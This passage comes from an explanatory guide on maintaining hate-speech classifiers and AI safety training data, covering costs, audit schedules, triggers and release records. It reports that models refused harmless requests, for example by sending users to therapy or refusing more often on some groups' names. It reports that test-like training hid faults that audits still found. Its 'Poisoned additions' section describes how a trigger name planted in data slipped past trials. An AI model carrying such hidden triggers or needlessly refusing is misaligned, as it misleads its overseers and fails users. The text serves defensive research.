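| Dilemmas like the test, with acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

Training on cases like those in the test could nearly eliminate failures on it, but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The advice data did as well on the test as the largest set of dilemmas, with about a 28th as much text, and produced the best overall result on an audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can leave the developer worse off, because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there. They still consider it sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one jailbreak.

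The team attributes the original failures to stale data. Most of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chatting. It did not cover models that use software tools and act more independently. In another experiment, the team updated old training prompts by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools did not help answer them, yet misbehaviour on the dilemmas fell slightly faster during training. This is an easy way to renew old prompts when people start using a model differently.

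The evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, most of them small or medium-sized. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

### Writing new data from a written policy

Kutasov and colleagues generated the advice data from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave and why:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
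2. Have a model invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem related to a section.
3. Have it draft the user's message.
4. Have it review and improve that message.
5. Have it draft a response, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Give it the relevant section and have it rewrite the response to fit.

The last step mattered most. Without it, the rate of harmful actions on the test was 19%, while leaving out step 4 raised the rate only to 2%. A team with little money for human review should therefore spend it on the responses rather than the prompts.

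This method is convenient when a policy changes. If each example is labeled with its policy section and version, the maintainer can delete the examples for the changed section and generate new ones. People should check a sample of the new examples, because a model that misreads the new policy will repeat the mistake in every example.

The policy can also be training material. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models, before the usual alignment training, on generated documents that discuss a written specification of the models' behaviour. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the specification. A developer who changes a policy may therefore need to replace these documents as well as the examples of good behaviour.

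### Poisoned additions

Every update also gives someone a chance to slip in harmful training data. A common precaution is to inspect a new batch, or train a small model on it, before adding it to the rest. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that a batch can pass such a trial and still do harm in the full dataset.

In a harmless demonstration, researchers used 5,000 lists of numbers from a model that had instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the name Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 normal lists to the training data, with other names or no name in the requests, the model answered in German for 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and none of the others.

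This probably happened because the first set gave the model no way to separate the name from the task. The model linked German with making number lists, which didn't affect ordinary questions. In the normal lists, it saw the same task without the German influence, so the name became what distinguished the two. The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. In one experiment, misaligned answers under a particular instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when most of the training data was clean, but did not rise under a normal instruction.

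These controlled experiments used small models, and the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples. Still, before adding a new batch to the training data, a maintainer should compare a model trained on the old data with one trained on the old and new data together. The test questions should include names, formats and phrases that are common in the new batch but rare elsewhere, because a hidden effect may appear only when one of them is present. If maintainers record who supplied each example, they can remove a suspicious contributor's work and retrain the model.

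### Keeping part of every batch for testing

Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. At an accuracy of about 65%, that many comparisons give a margin of error of three percentage points. Older test sets can't measure accuracy on newer responses because they contain older ones. Even refreshed public tests can't fully replace these held-out comparisons, because they don't sample a developer's own model and users.

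The team should split the batch into training and test sets before anyone trains on it, and keep each conversation within one set. Anthropic's conversations contain about four comparisons each, and the later ones repeat the earlier text. If two of the four go into the training set and two into the test set, the reward model will have been trained on part of the test text. The team should also keep some annotators' work out of training altogether, as in adversarial rounds.

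For red-team data, the team should also hold out at least one whole type of failure. Suppose a batch contains five types. The team trains on 80% of the examples of four types and holds out the other 20%, plus all examples of the fifth type. If failures on the held-out examples fall from 30% to 5% for the first four types but stay at 30% for the fifth, the training has probably fixed only the types it covered. If failures also fell for the fifth type, that would suggest a broader improvement. The team can check for forgetting by testing on the held-out parts of earlier batches, just as old test sets are used for detectors retrained weekly.

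### Checking for excessive refusal

Safety updates can make a model refuse harmless requests. Earlier in Anthropic's project, many models told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected red-team data. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, so the data showed the model what to avoid but seldom what a good reply looked like, and a flat refusal was an easy way to score well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. For future data collection, the researchers recommend having people choose the best response instead.

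Meta's annotators recorded which of two responses was better and whether each was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, and both were unsafe in 35%. The safety labels let a maintainer find the pairs where neither response is safe and write a better one. Meta also found that including 10% helpfulness data in the safety reward model's training data especially helped it rank two safe responses.

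The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the prompts in HH's harmlessness data than in those in its helpfulness data, so a model may learn to treat them as signs of a harmful request. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models, chosen because they had little earlier safety training, and found that HH could make models refuse harmless questions about some groups more than others.

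To check for this, a team can write contrast sets of prompts that share an alarming word or a group's name but differ in whether the request is harmful. For example, "How do I kill the weeds in my drive?" should get an answer. As with an updated classifier, the team should compare the old and new models on the same prompts, group by group, counting evasive replies as well as outright refusals. The team also needs a random sample of ordinary user prompts to estimate how often the model needlessly refuses real users.

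Small changes in the refusal rate on harmless prompts matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, and an update raises the refusal rate from 95% to 99% on those and from 0.5% to 1% on the rest. The new model refuses 40 more harmful requests and about 5,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the 40 are, but a test containing only harmful prompts would measure the improvement and not the additional refusals of harmless requests.

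## Choosing a method, a budget and a schedule

Most maintainers can't afford every method, and one that cures one kind of staleness can be useless against another.

| Method | What it fixes | People needed | Time per cycle | Published cost | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling recent posts | Input drift | Annotators, someone who can weight a sample | Days to weeks | About 52 cents a post for three labels | Clear gains on some datasets, almost none on others | Finding too little hate, or only familiar kinds |
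| Adversarial rounds | Known weaknesses | Trained writers, checkers, an expert, an engineer | A day for 550 entries, a month for 10,000 | 33 cents a question from crowdworkers | Strong on written tests, weak on real posts | Unrealistic or mislabelled entries |
| Relabelling | Label drift | Annotators who know current rules and usage | Two weeks or more | About 52 cents an item for three labels | Sound in principle, few trials | Mistaking inconsistent annotators for changed norms |
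| Full retraining | A classifier that lacks the new data | An engineer | About a day | Mostly computing | Good, including one system in production | More false alarms for one group |
| Self-training | Gradual input drift | An engineer, annotators for spot checks | A week | Almost no labelling | One study, on jailbreaks | Repeating outdated labels |
| Refreshing a benchmark | Leaked or easy items, missing risks | Writers, reviewers, a statistician | Months to a year | Rarely published | Early | Scores that no one can compare |
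| New preference and red-team data | Responses from outdated models | Annotators, testers | A week per batch | $1.50 to $1.90 per red-team conversation in 2022 | One controlled comparison, on helpfulness | Needless refusals |

Retraining follows the first three methods rather than replacing them.

### What published projects cost

Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000, including pilot studies, to collect more than 150,000 question-answer pairs, or about 33 cents each. Workers earned 75 cents for writing five questions, which took two or three minutes, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. The experiment needed matched training sets, so each contained only 11,330 or 14,556 of the pairs. A maintainer who isn't running an experiment can keep far more.

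Crowdworkers can also be fast. Wallace and colleagues ran three collections in parallel, each gathering 550 statements per round, and a round took about 24 hours. Of the 11,000 statements that workers wrote against the retrained model, 6,911 passed checking, compared with 7,684 of the 11,000 ordinary ones. At that rate, a team that wants 10,000 usable adversarial entries would need to budget for about 16,000.

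Both teams recruited through Mechanical Turk, which has now closed. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* lists a basic fee of 20% of workers' pay. Prolific, another recruitment site, charges universities and non-profits 33.3% on top of pay and companies about 43%, according to its *What is your pricing?*, and recommends paying at least $12 an hour. Kaushik and colleagues paid $15 an hour, which came to $18 with Amazon's fee and would cost a university $20 on Prolific.

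Computing is a small expense for classifiers of this size. Kang and colleagues trained ContiGuard on each new kind of altered text in about nine minutes, using a fifth of their data (roughly 520 texts). Without the language model's notes, it classified about 220 texts a second, so a million posts would take about 76 minutes.

### A budget for four adversarial rounds

Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour, nearly 50% above the local living wage, and also paid them for training and meetings. Ten people worked for 12 weeks, and another ten joined for the last four weeks. The paper gives no total cost, but it has enough detail to estimate one.

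| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 41,255 entries | 5 minutes each, or about 3,440 hours | £55,000 |
| Training and meetings | Half a day per person, then 15 minutes per working day | £4,500 |
| Two experts | Half-time for 16 weeks at £30 an hour | £19,200 |
| Computing | 19 training runs, each taking a day on eight processors, at £1.50 per processor-hour | £5,500 |
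| Total | | £84,200 |

That is about £2.04 per entry, or £20,400 for a round of 10,000. The team needed the 19 runs to decide how many copies of each new entry to use.

The figure of five minutes per entry is a guess, and it matters more than any other in the table. At three minutes the first row falls to £33,000, and at eight it rises to £88,000. Five minutes would mean each annotator worked about 21 hours a week, which is plausible for people on flexible hours. A team can replace the guess with a measured figure by timing the first 200 entries.

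Pay could change the total just as much. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for red-teaming jobs open to US residents in early December 2026, with medians on individual platforms from $50 to $150. At $90, the same 3,440 hours would cost about $310,000. These are advertised rates rather than actual pay, and testing the newest language models may require skills that writing short hateful posts does not.

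### Paying people or a language model to label

Language models have made training labels very cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with GPT-5.2's on German TikTok comments, some of them hostile to immigrants. The human labels cost 8.3 cents per comment, and GPT-5.2's cost about a tenth of a cent.

| Training labels | Cost | Macro F1 of one classifier |
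|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 |

Two of the other three classifiers also scored higher when trained on the largest set of GPT-5.2 labels than on the human labels, but the third scored lower, at 0.718 compared with 0.740. The human training labels came from one crowdworker per comment, so collecting three votes per comment might have narrowed the gap, but it would have cost more.

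The 8.3 cents is low because the work was quick. Six people made about 8,150 judgements in 26 hours, or one every 11 seconds. Each judgement cost about five cents, including Prolific's fee. Three votes on every comment would cost about 15 cents per comment, less than a third of the 52 cents that Rahman and colleagues paid for three labels per tweet. The budgets below use the 52-cent figure.

Model prices have fallen further. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of the model, would cost 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. If a policy and a post together take 2,000 tokens and the answer takes 300, labelling 10,000 posts with Luna costs $7.60.

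But the test comments came from the same months as the training comments, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 labels slang newer than its training data. Every version of the language models that Hakimi and colleagues tried also labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Classifiers trained on the models' labels were also more confident when wrong. With GPT-5.2's labels, between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would therefore catch fewer of the mistakes.

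People should still label the test set. Labelling the 1,200 test comments, with three to six votes each, took a little over half of all the human judgements and cost about $220. With $28 for GPT-5.2's training labels and $6 for filtering out irrelevant comments, the whole dataset costs roughly $255.

Clearer questions were another cheap improvement. In a pilot with one broad question, annotators barely agreed (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175, where 0 means agreement no better than chance). Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two, asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha. The split also made GPT-5.2's labels agree better with people's. A team should test its questions on 50 or 100 posts before paying for thousands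 of labels.

### Including annotators' health in the cost

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 content moderators working for international contractors and a smaller group of moderators in the United States. In both samples, about 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. In clinical interviews, the US moderators had much more severe post-traumatic symptoms than a comparison group of data labellers and technical-support staff.

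The US study had only 45 participants, and its percentages are consistent with a group of only 19 moderators. Moderators also see graphic images and videos, so these rates may not apply to people who read or write hateful text. The results are still a good reason to plan for harm, especially because Gauthier and colleagues see similar risks in red-teaming.

They found that the amount of exposure alone didn't explain who was unwell. People who rated their workplace culture poorly had more symptoms of depression, although depression may itself make a workplace seem worse. The recommendations include limits on daily exposure, supportive teams and training in coping skills. A paid 15-minute break after every 45 minutes of work, for example, would raise the cost of writing and checking from £55,000 to about £73,000.

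Annotators chosen from the targeted group may face concentrated exposure to hatred of people like themselves. Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026) raised this concern about queer annotators, but they also gave examples of annotators unfamiliar with queer culture labelling drag performances and health discussions as harmful. Only four people took part in that exercise, so it shows a risk but not how common it is. A maintainer can reduce both problems by asking group members to judge reclaimed terms and other ambiguous posts, and giving blatant abuse to a wider team or a language model.

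### A quarterly audit or a yearly relabelling

At 52 cents an item, relabelling a 10,000-item dataset once a year costs $5,200. Each quarterly audit of 1,000 items costs $520, or $1,040 with a second round of labelling to measure how consistent the annotators are. Four audits with the second round cost $4,160 a year, which is 80% of the cost of relabelling everything.

If changes happen at random times, a quarterly audit finds one after six weeks on average, and a yearly check after six months. But an audit corrects only the items in its sample, so the rest of an affected topic still needs relabelling.

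A cheaper compromise is to measure consistency once a year instead of every quarter, provided the annotators and guidelines stay the same. The audits then cost $2,600. If they show that one topic with 2,000 items has changed, relabelling it adds $1,040, for a total of $3,640. Yearly relabelling is better when the changes are spread across the whole dataset.

### Fixed dates and triggers

Updating on fixed dates is easy to plan for and catches slow changes that nobody notices at the time, but it works badly for shocks. At the German newspaper that Justen and colleagues studied, the penalty for using old training data jumped between January and March 2020. A newspaper that retrained every January would have had the problem for the rest of the year.

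A trigger is an event or measurement that starts an update early. Some triggers need no statistics:

- When a policy changes, the maintainer relabels the affected items before the new rule takes effect.
- After a major news event, the maintainer samples posts about the people involved within days.
- When moderators report a new term, the maintainer collects examples and tests the classifier on them.
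- When a company replaces a model or closes a scoring service, the maintainer reruns the tests that depend on it.

A rise in missed hate is harder to judge, because the number of misses varies from month to month even when nothing has changed. Suppose a classifier normally misses 20% of hateful posts, and each month people label enough random posts to find 250 hateful ones. The classifier should miss about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 6.3.

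The table compares three rules. Under the last one, if a sample has 61 or more misses, the team labels a second sample of the same size and starts an update only if that sample also has at least 61.

| Rule | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a rise to 25% in a given month | Chance of catching a rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 or more misses | 5% | 47% | 61% | 98% |
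| 66 or more misses | 0.9% | 10% | 33% | 91% |
| 61 or more, twice | 0.3% | 3% | 37% | 96% |

The 5% rule would start a needless update in almost half of all years. Confirming each alarm with a second sample would prevent nearly all of these updates, and it is slightly better at catching real changes than a higher threshold. On average, false alarms would require a second sample less than once a year.

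All of this depends on knowing the normal miss rate. If a team assumes it is 20% but it is actually 22%, the two-sample rule's chance of a false alarm in a year rises from 3% to 38%. One month's sample is too small to establish the normal rate, so a team should pool at least four months of results before turning on the trigger.

Each monthly sample costs $1,300 if one post in ten is hateful, but the $26,000 calculated earlier if only one in 200 is. Few teams could justify spending $26,000 every month. A cheaper warning sign is the number of posts that the classifier passed but moderators confirmed as hateful after users reported them. This number also rises when users report more or the platform grows, so a jump is a reason to label a sample before deciding whether to retrain.

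### A plan for a small research group

A university group that maintains a public dataset of 10,000 posts could do the following once a year:

1. Audit 1,000 old items, with a repeat round ($1,040).
2. Relabel the topics whose labels have changed, assumed here to be 2,000 items ($1,040).
3. Have people label 2,000 recent posts for a new test set ($1,040), using a mixed sample if hate is rare.
4. Have a language model label 20,000 more for training (about $15), after checking its labels against people's on a few hundred posts.
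5. Retrain a classifier and compare it with last year's on both the old and new test sets.
6. Publish the new version with the date of the next review.

This comes to about $3,100, plus the group's own time. If the tests reveal a specific weakness, such as a new use of emoji, the group could add one adversarial round of 2,000 entries for about £4,100 ($5,400). The emoji project got nearly all its improvement from a first round of about that size. A group with less money should keep the first three steps and skip the adversarial round, because it can't tell whether anything else worked if its test set is outdated.

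### A plan for a large platform

A large platform should label posts continuously. A mixed sample of 10,000 posts a month would cost $62,400 a year and supply both training examples and an estimate of missed hate. That estimate would be rough, because a month's sample might include only seven hateful posts that the classifier and users had both missed, as in the earlier example. Three months of samples would provide about 21, enough to detect a doubling but not a small rise.

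The platform can retrain from scratch every month, and sooner after a trigger. The old classifier should stay in service until the new one passes the tests for forgetting, new language and false alarms by group. Two adversarial rounds of 10,000 entries a year, each aimed at a weakness found in the monthly samples, would add about $54,000. The total is about $117,000, excluding salaries for permanent staff, computing for monthly retraining and extra care for annotators.

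Policy writers also need to work with the data team. If the data team learns of a new rule two weeks in advance, it can relabel the affected items and prepare test cases before moderators start applying the rule. Otherwise the classifier will keep enforcing the old rule for at least as long as that work takes.

### What to publish with each version

Vidgen and colleagues published a data statement with their dataset. It explains why they created the texts, which language they used, who wrote and labelled the entries and when, and what kinds of text the dataset contains. It also records that 55% of the annotators had been targets of online abuse. This is a good model for a first release, but later releases also need a record of what changed, as in this invented example.

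| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and dates | Version 3, released March 2027, with posts from October to December 2026 |
| Changes | 2,000 test posts and 20,000 training posts added, 620 labels changed, 45 posts deleted |
| Guidelines | Version 6, with a list of differences from version 5 |
| Sampling | The group and weight of each post |
| Source of each label | Annotator ID, or the model's name, version and instructions |
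| Annotators | Number, training, pay and languages, with no personal details |
| Scores | Last year's classifier and this year's, each on the old and new test sets |
| Known errors | Item numbers and a description of each problem |
| Cost | Hours of labelling, fees and computing |
| Next review | March 2028, or earlier if the policy changes |

Known errors should have their own entry because maintainers often find them too late. After finishing their paper, Vidgen and colleagues discovered 18 edited texts that should have had the opposite label to their originals but didn't. They left the texts in the dataset and explained how to find them. That was better than quietly correcting the file, which would have left two different datasets under one name. The next version is the place to fix such errors, with the old labels kept available so that researchers can reproduce earlier results.
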